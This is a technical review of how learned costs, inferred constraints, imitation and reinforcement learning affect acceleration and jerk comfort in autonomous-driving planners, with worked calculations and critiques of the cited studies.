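With the learned score, the test team noted jerky driving about a fifth as often. But the measured rate of brake taps, defined as braking with jerk above 4.25 m/s³, hardly changed. The score may have improved things that people notice but that don't register at this threshold, or the team may have judged the driving generously. In a detailed simulation, the score reduced brake taps and jerk violations but slightly increased violations of the acceleration limit.

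DriveIRL had the lowest jerk of all the planners in simulation, but its road results look worse. Its safety driver took over every 1.4 miles, and Tomov and colleagues think the sudden braking in those takeovers made the ride less comfortable. The car also tended to brake too early and too abruptly with the filter that removes unsafe candidate trajectories, which may leave no smooth one to choose.

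Other recent work uses a learned reward to train a policy rather than to choose between candidates. *IRL-VLA* (2025) builds a reward model by inverse reinforcement learning and trains a driving policy against it. The policy scored 45.0 overall in the 2025 NAVSIM challenge, which does not show how comfortable its driving was. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a vision-language model to judge driving. Using this model as a reward made several planners safer but slightly less efficient.

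*DriveReward* also tests comfort on the Bench2Drive benchmark, where the comfort score is unreliable. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an analysis of eight models in which that score correlated at 0.97 with how long the car stood still. The road test of TreeIRL is therefore the best recent evidence that a learned score can improve comfort, but it covers only speed control within a lane.

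### One cost for many drivers

Pooling demonstrations from different drivers can produce a style that none of them has. Suppose half the drivers in the earlier example always make the slow stop and the other half always make the hard one. The slow and hard stops have equal cost only if the weight on duration is four times the weight on squared jerk. With any positive weights in that ratio, the gentle stop has a lower cost than both. A planner that minimises this cost will always make the gentle stop, which nobody demonstrated.

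Researchers at Mitsubishi Electric's laboratory, MERL, fitted a planner both to individual drivers and to a pooled group. *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning* (Menner, Berntorp and colleagues, 2019) covered four drivers. *Inverse Learning for Data-driven Calibration of Model-based Statistical Path Planning* (Menner, Berntorp and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to five drivers, who each drove for half an hour on a simulated oval track with a gaming steering wheel.

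The planner has four goals: stay near the lane centre, hold a target speed, keep accelerations low and keep a distance from other vehicles. Instead of using maximum entropy, the method treats each departure from a goal as random and estimates its variance from the driving. A small variance means the driver stays close to that goal, so it has the same effect as a large weight. One driver, who had professional test-driving training, hardly slowed down for bends and had a variance of 1.63 for the speed goal, while everyone else's was above 10.

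Learning changes only this calibration. The planner keeps its own rules for avoiding collisions and obeying traffic law, so it doesn't copy all of the driver's habits. For instance, three of the drivers exceeded the 50 km/h target on the straights, but their planners almost never did.

Menner and colleagues then ran the planners on a circle with a radius of 25 metres, much tighter than any bend the drivers had taken.

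| Planner fitted to | Speed (km/h) | Lateral acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 2 | 13.8 | 0.6 |
| Driver 5 | 20.7 | 1.3 |
| Driver 4 | 20.8 | 1.3 |
| Driver 1 | 23.2 | 1.7 |
| All five | 28.3 | 2.5 |
| Driver 3 (performance style) | 48.2 | 7.2 |

The lateral accelerations follow from speed² × curvature. The pooled planner is faster than four of the five individual planners and far slower than the fifth. Pooling may not be the only cause, because the pooled planner also used standard values for the shape of the comfort goal instead of fitted ones. Still, one unusual driver in five can noticeably change a shared calibration. Driver 3 sat in front of a simulator screen and probably felt none of the 7 m/s² of lateral acceleration, which is another reason not to average that driver's style into a car for passengers.

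Sorting the recordings into groups before fitting can help if the groups differ in ways that matter for comfort. *HAD-Gen* (2025) fits maximum-entropy rewards to human driving to generate simulated traffic. It grades driving by risk, using time to collision and the time gap to the car ahead. Two drivers who keep the same gap may still brake very differently, so a comfort cost would need groups based on acceleration and jerk as well.

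### Why a weight is not a limit

A learned cost puts a price on jerk, and the planner will pay that price if it gains enough in return. Suppose the weight on squared jerk is 1, as in the hand-written reward of *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026). A planner can complete a manoeuvre, such as merging into a gap, only with a half-second pulse of constant jerk. Completing it lowers the rest of the cost by 50. The planner goes ahead if

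1 × jerk² × 0.5 ≤ 50,

which is true for any jerk up to 10 m/s³. In general,

largest accepted jerk = √( gain / (weight × duration) ).

With a gain of 200, the planner accepts a jerk of 20 m/s³. Raising the weight to 4 lowers this to 10 m/s³, but it also halves the jerk the car accepts in ordinary driving, where a smoother ride may not be worth the delay. A gain of 800 would again allow 20 m/s³, and no finite weight can set a maximum jerk for every possible gain.

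Engineers who knew the largest possible gain could calculate a maximum jerk from the formula. But they deliberately give collisions a very large penalty, so the maximum would be high. With a collision penalty of 1,000, it is about 45 m/s³, far above any jerk the Delft participants felt.

In practice, other parts of the planner set the bounds on jerk and acceleration. TreeIRL's tree search uses a hand-written cost with a weight of 0.05 on squared jerk and a collision penalty of 10 times the squared closing speed. Hitting a car at a closing speed of 5 m/s therefore adds 250 to the cost, and a single step would need a jerk of about 71 m/s³ to add as much through the jerk term. The search never plans such a jerk, because it can choose only from jerks of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 m/s³, and it keeps acceleration between −7 and 2 m/s².

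The car can still brake more sharply than the search planned. Tomov and colleagues suspect that this happened when they paired the search with a slower program that refined its plans. While that program worked on one plan, the search ran several more times, each time as if the car had carried out its last command. The planned braking therefore built up well ahead of the real braking, and the next plan to get through required a sudden hard stop.

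DriveIRL's learned score restrains extreme jerk even less than a squared penalty does. The network compresses each feature's score into the range from −1 to 1 before multiplying it by a weight, so the jerk term can lower the total by no more than twice its weight, however high the jerk. The 5 m/s² limit on braking comes from the range of accelerations that engineers chose for the generator.

Planners accept more jerk in exchange for other gains when training rewards them for it, though the measured increases can be small. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compares two versions of the planner Plan-R1, one trained by imitation and one trained further by reinforcement learning. The further training improved the planner's nuPlan score and progress, but average peak jerk rose from 0.77 to 0.84 m/s³ with replayed traffic and from 0.81 to 0.96 m/s³ with traffic that reacted to the car.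 Most passengers would not notice either increase, since the smallest difference people notice averages about 0.5 m/s³. The averages do not show what happened in the few scenes where a sharp jerk brought the largest gains.

### The case for trade-offs

A supporter of learned costs can reply that driving involves trade-offs, so a planner that never gives up comfort would drive badly. A driver should brake harder for a child than for a red light, and a single comfort limit cannot represent that difference. In the MERL experiment, all five drivers were more inclined to sacrifice comfort in traffic, though the effect was close to zero for driver 3.

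Benchmarks that apply fixed thresholds can penalise this kind of driving. Bench2Drive uses nuPlan's comfort thresholds, but it tests emergencies and other rare situations in which the right response is often to brake hard or swerve sharply. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* found that, across 20 planners, those with higher driving scores tended to have lower comfort scores (correlation −0.73). This is probably due in part to the comfort score being higher for cars that stand still, but even without that flaw, the thresholds would count a justified emergency stop as a fault.

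This argument shows why one comfort limit should not apply in all circumstances, but it is a weaker reason to rely on learned weights alone, because the recordings mostly show small trade-offs. A driver who accepts a jerk of 2 m/s³ to save a second at a junction reveals little about what a passenger would accept to avoid a crash, yet the squared penalty extends the same curve to both. The formula also allows large jerks for gains unrelated to safety. If the reward for reaching a turn is high enough, it permits the same 10 m/s³ for catching the turn as for avoiding a pedestrian. That would be dangerous for standing passengers, who could not keep their balance at jerks above about 3 m/s³ in Hirshfeld's tests.

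Some planners therefore exclude certain decisions from the learned cost. Mo and colleagues fix the weight on collision risk, so that a passenger in a hurry, for example, cannot lower it, and add a separate safety supervisor. The planner can still trade collision risk against other terms in the cost.

*Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that learns a reward from demonstrations that ignore certain rules, then restricts the policy to actions that satisfy those rules. The same restriction applies when the method estimates the value of later actions. In simulated lane changes, about 30 minutes of demonstrations were enough for competent driving. The method could also hold jerk below a fixed limit, whatever the gain from exceeding it, but engineers would have to supply the limit because the method does not learn its constraints from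 the drivers.

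## Inferring limits from what drivers never do

Constraint inference learns from recordings of drivers the limits that engineers have to supply to Kalweit and colleagues' method. Given the driver's goal, it identifies actions that would have served that goal better than what the driver did, and infers that the driver treats those actions as forbidden.

Suppose a driver wants to stop at the red light as quickly as possible but never brakes at more than 2 m/s². If the braking builds up and eases off at the same jerk, stopping from 10 m/s takes

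5 + 2 / jerk seconds.

That is 6 seconds at a jerk of 2 m/s³ and 5.5 seconds at 4 m/s³. A jerk limit of 2 m/s³ would explain why a driver always takes 6 seconds, half a second longer than necessary, at every light.

A penalty on jerk, like those learned in the previous section, would explain the absence of harder stops as well as a fixed limit would. Recordings of ordinary stops cannot show which explanation is right, because the two differ only when drivers have more to gain from stopping harder. Constraint inference avoids the problem by fixing the cost function in advance, so the limits it infers are only as good as that assumption.

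### Searching for a consistent forbidden set

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, start from demonstrations that are safe and close to optimal. They also need to know the cost of each task, how the vehicle responds to its controls, and how far those controls can go. Their method has four steps:

1. For each demonstration, generate many trajectories that complete the same task at a lower cost. The generator takes one such trajectory, alters it by a random amount in a random direction without leaving the set of cheaper trajectories, and repeats.
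2. Divide the quantity of interest, such as jerk, into cells.
3. Mark every cell that a demonstration visited as allowed. Each cheaper trajectory must visit at least one forbidden cell, since otherwise the driver would have preferred it. An integer program, which here searches over yes-or-no values, looks for a set of forbidden cells that meets all these conditions.
4. Declare each remaining cell allowed in turn. If the program then finds no solution, that cell is certainly forbidden.

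At the red light, the cells might cover jerks of up to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 4 m/s³. The driver's own stop stays in the lowest cell, so that cell is allowed. A stop that builds up at 2.5 m/s³ and eases off at 3.5 m/s³ takes 5.7 seconds, so at least one of the upper cells is forbidden, but it could be either. A stop that keeps the driver's own build-up and only eases off at 3.5 m/s³ takes 5.8 seconds. The highest cell is the only one it enters that isn't known to be allowed, so that cell must be forbidden. Chou and colleagues vary short stretches of a demonstration to isolate forbidden cells in this way.

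Better-scoring trajectories that demonstrators avoided add a lot of information. Chou and colleagues hid a U-shaped forbidden area in a grid of 25 squares, which allows 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible forbidden sets. Four demonstrations alone left 256 possible sets, and adding the avoided trajectories reduced that to 3. More demonstrations would not have narrowed these down further, because no task has a better-scoring path through just one of the two squares still in doubt.

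Their closest test to a comfort limit used a simulated robot that slips on steep ground. The method recovered the slope limit of 0.05 exactly from a single demonstration. However, it was given slope as the relevant quantity, and the true limit lay on the edge of a cell.

The method can prove only that values just beyond a limit are forbidden. Suppose the true limit on acceleration is 3 m/s² and acceleration can change by at most 1 m/s² per time step. A trajectory that does better on the driver's objective can go up to 4 m/s² for one step and come back, which shows that values between 3 and 4 m/s² are forbidden. A trajectory that reaches 5 m/s² must first pass through that range, which may be the only reason it is ruled out. The demonstrations therefore don't establish that 5 m/s² is itself forbidden, though an engineer would sensibly assume so. Chou and colleagues prove that, in general,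 only the outer layer of a forbidden region can be learned with certainty, and that this layer is only as deep as the system can move in one time step.

The grid is also a practical obstacle. Five quantities with 20 cells each already make 3.2 million cells.

### Choosing the limit that explains the most

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank candidate constraints by probability. They use the maximum-entropy model from the previous section, with a known reward in place of the learned cost. A constraint removes trajectories from Z, the sum over everything the driver could have done, which makes all the remaining ones more probable. If the removed trajectories held a share q of the total probability, each demonstration becomes 1 / (1 − q) times as probable. The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as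 possible without removing a demonstration. The algorithm builds up a set of constraints one at a time:

1. Compute what share of trajectories would contain each state, action or feature if the driver pursued the goal without constraints.
2. Discard every candidate that occurs in a demonstration.
3. Forbid the remaining candidate with the largest share.
4. Recompute the expected behaviour and repeat, until a further constraint hardly improves the match with the demonstrations.

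Choosing constraints one at a time does not always produce the best set, but the result removes at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best set of the same size. The stopping rule matters more, because without it the algorithm could go on to forbid everything the drivers happened not to do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another safeguard, a penalty that grows with the number of constraints.

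Here is how the algorithm would choose between limits on jerk, with invented numbers for ten recorded stops.

| Candidate limit (m/s³) | Expected share of stops above it | Recorded stops above it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4 |
| 3 | 30% | 0 |
| 4 | 15% | 0 |
| 5 | 5% | 0 |

The algorithm discards the limit of 2 m/s³ and picks 3 m/s³, after which the two looser limits would rule out nothing more. If the candidates were more finely spaced, it would pick a value just above the highest jerk in the recordings. For a single threshold, maximum likelihood therefore gives nearly the same answer as taking the highest recorded value, and it has the same weakness. The assumed goal adds a way to judge whether the absence of higher values is evidence of a limit.

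### How many demonstrations it takes

If drivers had no limit, jerk would exceed 3 m/s³ in 30 per cent of stops, according to the model in the example. The probability that none of ten stops would exceed this level is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so a limit is a plausible explanation. With three stops the probability is 34 per cent, and chance would be an adequate explanation. Inferring a limit takes more demonstrations when the model predicts high jerk less often.

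| Expected share above the limit | None in 3 stops | None in 10 stops | None in 100 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 3% | practically 0 |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |

The probability falls below 5 per cent after 9 stops in the first row and about 300 in the last. These figures assume that the stops are independent. Ten stops by one unhurried driver on one trip provide much less evidence than ten stops by ten different drivers.

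Testing many candidate constraints at once makes false positives likely. If the model gives each of 100 harmless actions a 30 per cent chance of appearing in a trajectory, about three of them, on average, will be missing from ten demonstrations by chance. Scobee and Sastry saw this in a simulated grid, where the algorithm inferred more false constraints with fewer demonstrations or a laxer stopping rule. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very lax rule, the model could match the recorded behaviour closely even though many of its constraints were false.

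Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. It found the obstacle but also marked three spots that were not part of it. They had already learned the volunteers' goal from recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. Researchers have no such baseline for comfort, because drivers always dislike being thrown about. Recording the same drivers alone and with a passenger might come closest, but it would show only the extra care they take for someone else.

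### Imperfect drivers

Real drivers fall short of these assumptions in two ways. They waste time for no reason, and they sometimes exceed their own limits.

Wasted time makes limits look stricter than they are. A driver who takes 6 seconds to stop after a moment's inattention seems to be avoiding every faster stop. Chou and colleagues allow for this with a margin of 10 per cent. When the objective is to minimise time, a trajectory that takes less than 90 per cent as long as the demonstration counts as certainly forbidden, and between 90 and 100 per cent the probability falls steadily to zero. For the 6-second stop, the probability of being forbidden would be 83 per cent for a 5.5-second alternative and 33 per cent for a 5.8-second one. They applied this rule to demonstrations from people who steered around a box and between trees in a driving simulator. The recovered obstacle map had the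 largest error of all their experiments, which they had expected because the rule sometimes mislabels trajectories.

Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. A single stop with a jerk of 3.2 m/s³ among a thousand gentler ones would therefore prevent it from learning a limit of 3 m/s³.

Tolerating a few violations solves this but takes more data. If drivers had no limit at 3 m/s³, the probability of seeing no violations in ten stops would be 3 per cent, and the probability of seeing at most one would be 15 per cent. Over 20 stops, the probability of seeing at most one falls to 0.8 per cent.

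In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) learn a soft constraint, which has to hold only on average over many trajectories. Their method first trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint. It then adjusts the constraint to penalise the trained policies as heavily as possible, while keeping the human drivers' average penalty within a set allowance. Repeating these steps gradually rules out policies that earn more reward than the drivers did.

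Rides can be very uneven even when the average is within the allowance. If the allowance is an average of one jolt per ride, a car can give nine passengers a smooth trip and the tenth passenger ten jolts. Engineers also have to choose the allowance, just as they choose a percentile when they take a threshold from recorded driving. If they tolerate violations in 1 per cent of moments, they have in effect chosen the 99th percentile.

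Constraint inference can also go wrong when the demonstrations contain violations. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) deliberately added violations to 20, 50 or 80 per cent of trajectories in simulated robot tasks. As that share rose, the trained policies broke the true constraint more often. The maximum-entropy method performed best, but it too did much worse at 80 per cent.

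### Speed and distance on German motorways

The driving part of Liu and colleagues' benchmark uses highD, a collection of drone recordings from German motorways. In 3,041 scenarios, a simulated car drives among vehicles that repeat their recorded movements. The methods had to recover a top speed of 40 m/s (144 km/h) and a minimum distance of 20 metres from other vehicles. The benchmark includes no limit on jerk or acceleration.

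Liu and colleagues trained software drivers that were given the two limits, then recorded how they drove. They did not use human drivers because nobody knows exactly which limits humans observe, so the inferred limits could not have been checked. They then used four methods to try to recover each limit from the recordings. The table shows how often the resulting policies broke the true limit in test runs.

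| Method | Speed limit | Distance limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation | 14% | 19% |
| Classifier | 33% | 33% |
| Maximum entropy | 31% | 41% |
| Distribution over possible constraints | 24% | 31% |

Adversarial imitation had the lowest rates, but its cars left the road far more often than those trained with the other methods and earned much less reward. The maximum-entropy method uses a neural network to extend Scobee and Sastry's approach to continuous motion, as in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

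The two limits are not estimates of what people tolerate. Liu and colleagues tried a top speed of 35 m/s, but many recorded cars were already faster at the start of a scenario. With a minimum distance of 40 metres or more, even software drivers given the limit kept leaving the road to maintain the gap.

In small grid worlds, where the forbidden squares are easy to see, the methods usually marked too many squares as forbidden. Most of the methods still produced policies that closely matched the demonstrators' behaviour. A car can therefore drive just like its demonstrators even when its learned limits are too strict, and the error may not show until the car needs a manoeuvre that they never performed.

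### Constraints learned from human traffic

*How To Not Drive* (Rezaee and Yadmellat, 2021) uses recordings of human drivers on the US-101 motorway. A planner chooses the best-scoring of 91 candidate trajectories, made by combining 7 lateral positions with 13 speeds. A network trained on the human driving then measures how unusual each point of the chosen trajectory is. A second network learns to forbid the unusual points and allow those from the human driving, and the planner chooses again under the new constraint.

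In the final test, 0.5 per cent of plans led to a collision and 0.3 per cent left the road. In another 1.6 per cent of cases, the constraint ruled out all 91 candidates, so the car would have needed a fallback rule. The test covered single plans among vehicles that did not react, so it provides little evidence about performance over a continuous drive.

The learned constraint limits where the car may be relative to lane markings and other vehicles. Jerk remained in the planner's hand-written cost function. Rezaee and Yadmellat see this division as an advantage because engineers can retune the cost function without retraining the network.

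Gaurav and colleagues learned a constraint from about 100 highD trajectories, using only the car's speed and its distance to the vehicle in front. It required 60 to 80 metres between the centres of the vehicles at 20 m/s and 125 to 150 metres at 40 m/s, or roughly 3 to 4 seconds at both speeds. That is well above the two-second gap usually recommended to drivers. The true limit is unknown, but the recorded drivers may have had plenty of room, in which case the constraint reflects light traffic rather than the shortest distance drivers would accept.

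In a second test, on about 1,000 motorway lane changes, the learned constraint mainly forbade moving away from the target lane. At 2.5 metres from the centre of that lane, it allowed any sideways speed in the tested range, and it set no limit on how abruptly the car could move across.

### DRIVE and its zero violations

The most recent of these driving studies comes closer to comfort. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, learn a function φ that scores each step from one state of the car to the next, with low values for steps typical of human drivers:

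probability of the next state ∝ exp(−φ).

The planner may take only steps for which φ is at most 0.05. The car's state includes acceleration, so φ could in principle capture an aversion to sudden changes, but engineers cannot read a limit in m/s³ from it. Geng and colleagues set the explicit limits by hand, at 13.9 m/s for speed and 5 m/s² for acceleration.

They trained φ on one recording from inD, a dataset of urban junctions, and tested it on another inD recording, on roundabouts from rounD and on motorways from highD. They report that, without retraining, the learned constraint had a 0.00 per cent violation rate on rounD and highD.

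This result is weaker than it looks, because φ determines what counts as a violation. On the inD recordings, all four planning methods scored between 0 and 0.08 per cent, so the measure hardly distinguishes them. The published training formula also treats the normalising term, the counterpart of Z, as a constant. As written, the formula gives its best score to a φ that is zero everywhere, which would forbid nothing. The software may handle the term differently, but a zero violation rate cannot rule out a φ that forbids nothing.

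The other results are weaker. The violation rate for the collision constraint was 4.7 per cent on rounD and 4.6 per cent on highD. Acceleration almost always stayed within 5 m/s², but the available actions reached only 2 m/s² in each direction, or 2.8 m/s² combined, so the planner did not need to learn that limit. The convex planner's acceleration differed from the human drivers' by 3.18 m/s² on average, compared with 1.72 m/s² for a plain search method, although Geng and colleagues describe its driving as smoother than that of the alternatives.

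### What recordings of driving cannot reveal

None of these driving studies recovered a numerical limit on acceleration or jerk. Researchers could try to recover one from existing recordings by making jerk an input to the constraint and assuming that drivers want to save time. Even with unlimited data, though, they could not recover some limits.

Drivers never come near some limits. Nobody routinely brakes hard enough to hurt a belted passenger, so ordinary recordings cannot show where injury begins. They also cannot show when a standing passenger would fall over, because passengers don't stand in cars. If the assumed goal favors hard braking, the algorithm will place a limit just above the hardest braking in the recordings, even though the bodily limit may be much higher.

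Other limits go undetected because the assumed goal gives drivers no reason to cross them. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed one forbidden move in its grid because the move led away from the destination, so nobody would have made it anyway. Similarly, if drivers are assumed only to minimise distance, their demonstrations on a straight road can't reveal a jerk limit, because a jerky drive is no shorter than a smooth one. A jerk limit is also harder to detect if the assumed goal already penalises jerk. If the penalty lowers the expected share of high-jerk stops from 30 to 1 per cent, the algorithm needs about 300 demonstrations instead of 9 to detect an additional limit.

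An algorithm can also make the opposite mistake and treat a habit as a prohibition. Drivers who see red lights from far away may never brake harder than 2 m/s² because they never need to. Limits in the data can also come from the car or the law. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never accelerates above 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak, and never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit. An algorithm would find both constraints but could not tell either from a comfort limit, and the acceleration constraint would be wrong for a car with a stronger engine.

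Researchers could separate habits from limits by paying the same drivers for every second they save on a test track. If the drivers then brake at 3 m/s² without hesitation, 2 m/s² was a habit. If they still refuse, 2 m/s² is more likely to be a limit, although a passenger's limit may be lower.

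## Imitation and reinforcement learning without a stated limit

Many policies learn to drive smoothly without an explicit comfort limit, whether inferred or specified by hand. In behaviour cloning, smoothness comes only from copying smooth drivers, while in reinforcement learning it depends on the reward and the actions available to the policy.

### Close to the human path but uncomfortable

Behaviour cloning usually trains a policy to minimise the distance between its planned positions and the driver's. A plan that stays very close to a smooth drive may still not be smooth.

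Suppose a driver travels straight ahead at constant speed, and the policy's path swings from side to side around the driver's by up to 3 cm. If the swing follows a sine curve with frequency f, then

peak lateral acceleration = 0.03 × (2πf)²,

peak jerk = 0.03 × (2πf)³.

| Swings per second | Mean squared position error (m²) | Peak lateral acceleration (m/s²) | Peak jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
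| 0.2 | 0.00045 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.00045 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.00045 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.00045 | 4.7 | 60 |

The position error is the same in every row, so training on it alone penalizes fast swings no more than slow ones. A sideways pulse like the one-second swing would count as "Bad" on the Delft scale. A path that stays 30 cm to one side of the driver's feels just as smooth as the original, but its squared error is 200 times that of the swings.

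In a real car, the controller and the steering would damp the fastest swings. Developers can also include acceleration errors in the training loss, or have the policy output a smooth curve instead of separate points. These measures make the policy's imitation more accurate or smoother, but they don't set a maximum for jerk.

### How small errors build up

A system trained to copy a driver makes small errors that take it into situations the driver was never in, and it has to handle those too. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues argue in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) that collecting more recordings does not by itself solve this problem.

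At 15 m/s, a heading error of half a degree moves a car sideways by 13 cm every second, or about half a metre in four seconds. Attentive drivers rarely drift this far, so the recordings contain few examples of a car returning to the lane centre. In the recordings, a car at any given moment is normally near the lane centre one second later. A policy that applies this pattern after a half-metre drift will plan to move the car back the whole distance within a second.

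For a sideways move of D metres in T seconds that follows a standard smooth curve (a fifth-degree polynomial, with no sideways speed or acceleration at either end),

peak acceleration ≈ 5.8 × D / T²,

peak jerk = 60 × D / T³.

Moving back by half a metre in four seconds takes a peak acceleration of 0.18 m/s² and a jerk of 0.5 m/s³. Doing it in one second takes 2.9 m/s² and 30 m/s³.

### Training on the policy's own drift

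One remedy is to let the policy drift during training and teach it to recover. Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, do this with a network that predicts the car's path over the next six seconds:

1. The network predicts a path from a recorded state.
2. The simulator moves the car along the first two seconds of that path.
3. The network predicts the remaining path from wherever the car has ended up, and the process repeats.
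4. Training compares each prediction with what remains of the recorded human path.

Training adjusts each prediction separately. If it could also adjust earlier predictions to make later ones easier, the network could learn to avoid difficult states instead of learning to recover from them. In tests, networks trained with these additional adjustments had the fewest collisions at the replanning interval used in training and did worse at other intervals.

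The results on nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving, show how errors accumulate. The network with ordinary training had an off-road rate of 1.0 per cent when the car followed a single six-second prediction. The rate rose to 5.7 per cent when the network made a new prediction every half second, each time from a state its earlier errors had produced. Under the same repeated prediction, a network trained on drifted states had a rate of 1.9 per cent. The two networks had the same collision rates for the first 1.5 seconds and diverged after that.

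Yadav and colleagues also checked comfort, because steering a car back to the recorded path after it has drifted might produce abrupt corrections. The table shows how often each signal exceeded its comfort threshold when the model made a new prediction every half second. The ranges are one standard deviation over repeated training runs.

| Signal | Ordinary training | Training on drifted states |
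|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | 0.125% ± 0.05 | 0.15% ± 0.04 |
| Longitudinal jerk | 0.44% ± 0.28 | 0.10% ± 0.06 |
| Lateral signals | negligible | negligible |

Jerk violations fell by about three quarters, while acceleration violations hardly changed. Yadav and colleagues attribute the lower jerk to smaller drift, which needs only small, gradual corrections. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin because violations were rare with both kinds of training and the two ranges for jerk just touch. The other cars also replayed their recorded movements and did not react.

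The nuScenes data contain only two positions per second, so a jerk value computed from them spans 1.5 seconds and misses short jolts. If the one-second swing in the first table ran along the road instead of across it, its true peak jerk would be 7.4 m/s³, but the value computed from positions half a second apart would be at most 1.9 m/s³.

The negligible lateral figures do not mean that the cars stayed in their lanes. Yadav and colleagues warn that comfort thresholds limit how quickly a car corrects its position, not how far it strays, so a slow drift can end in a lane departure without violating them. For example, a smooth sideways move of 1.5 metres over six seconds takes a car out of a typical lane with a peak acceleration of 0.24 m/s² and a peak jerk of 0.42 m/s³, both within even the cautious profile of Bae and colleagues.

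### Gigaflow's penalty on harsh motion

Reinforcement learning avoids the gap in the recordings, because the policy trains on whatever states its own driving produces. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used no human driving data at all. Their simulator at Apple, Gigaflow, fills its roads with copies of one policy, a method known as self-play, and a full training run covers 1.6 billion km. The policy earns rewards for reaching its goals and loses points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh motion. At each time step, the comfort penalty is

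w × (number of conditions met),

where the three conditions are

- longitudinal acceleration above 3 m/s² in either direction;
- lateral acceleration above 3 m/s²;
- longitudinal or lateral jerk above 5 m/s³.

Every simulated driver gets its own random weight w between 0 and 0.1, which the policy receives as an input. One network therefore learns a range of driving styles, and engineers can choose among them after training. With a weight near zero, for example, the policy takes turns more aggressively to stay centred in its lane.

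For their longest safety test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set w to 0.05 and the collision penalty to 3 points plus a tenth of the car's speed in m/s. The penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is then 4 points, the same as for 80 comfort violations. If we ignore the rewards the car would have earned after the crash, one violation is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of such a collision by more than 1.25 percentage points. A violation isn't worthwhile merely to save time, because a goal is worth 1 point and loses only 0.1 per cent of its value with each 0.3-second training step. Reaching it a second earlier therefore gains about 0.003 points.

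The penalty does little to encourage gentle driving below its thresholds. Braking at 2.9 m/s² incurs no penalty, although a backward pulse of only 2 m/s² counts as "Very bad" on the Delft scale. Above the threshold, braking at 5 m/s² incurs the same penalty as braking at 3.1 m/s².

Much of the restraint comes from the available actions instead. The policy can choose a longitudinal jerk of −15, −4, 0 or 4 m/s³ and a lateral jerk of −4, 0 or 4 m/s³. Only −15 m/s³ exceeds 5 m/s³ in magnitude, so the jerk penalty in effect applies only to sharp braking. The simulator also caps braking at 5 m/s² and lateral acceleration at 4 m/s².

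On nuPlan, the policy scored 96.4 for comfort, compared with 94.8 for PDM-Hybrid and about 99 for human drivers. In a separate test of realism, the policy's accelerations matched human recordings better than those of nine out of ten other learned models. But Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had added random noise to the simulated positions to imitate sensor errors. If the noise's standard deviation of 0.0125 is in metres, calculating acceleration from positions 0.1 seconds apart produces errors of about 3 m/s², so this match is poor evidence of a smooth ride.

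The range of weights does not come from passengers' ratings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights after training until the policy drives like an ideal recorded driver, which would reintroduce demonstrations. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that a penalty of any weight makes violations rarer but does not eliminate them. They found that policies trained without any such limits go well beyond the range of human driving.

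Others have had trouble reproducing Gigaflow's results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and intended to drive there. The policies performed worse than Gigaflow on two benchmarks, ignored stop signs and exploited loopholes in the reward at traffic lights. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple reward with one that adds terms such as comfort and lane alignment. Policies trained with either reward did worse among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model than among copies of themselves, and the gap was larger with the added terms. Because several terms changed at once, the comparison does not show whether the comfort term contributed to the larger gap.

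### PlanRL and its action range

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PlanRL*, let the policy choose an acceleration and a sideways target position, from which a planner draws a one-second trajectory. At each step, the reward is the sum of

- speed: 1 − |difference from the desired speed| / 6;
- position: −½ × distance from the route's centre line, in metres;
- heading: −1 × heading error, in radians;
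- steering: −0.1 if the steering command changes by more than 0.01;
- a penalty at the end of the drive for a collision, a traffic violation, leaving the route or getting stuck.

Only the reward's steering term relates to comfort, and there is no term for acceleration or jerk. The steering penalty equals the penalty for being 20 cm off the centre line or 0.6 m/s off the desired speed, and it is no larger for a violent swerve than for a slight twitch. Lim and colleagues do not explain how they chose its size.

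Lim and colleagues account for comfort mainly by limiting accelerations to between −3.2 and 3.5 m/s². They cite the Delft study for this compromise between comfort and manoeuvrability. However, de Winkel and colleagues tested nothing above 2 m/s², and their results would put both ends of the range in the "Terrible" category.

A separate check uses a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² to calculate how far the car could move sideways in one second. Starting with no sideways speed, it could move ½ × 3 × 1², or 1.5 metres. But the planned move must also end with no sideways speed, so its peak acceleration is about 8.7 m/s² by the formula for smooth moves. A car that replans often may never complete the move. Still, the check is meant to make trajectories easier to follow and does not work as a comfort limit.

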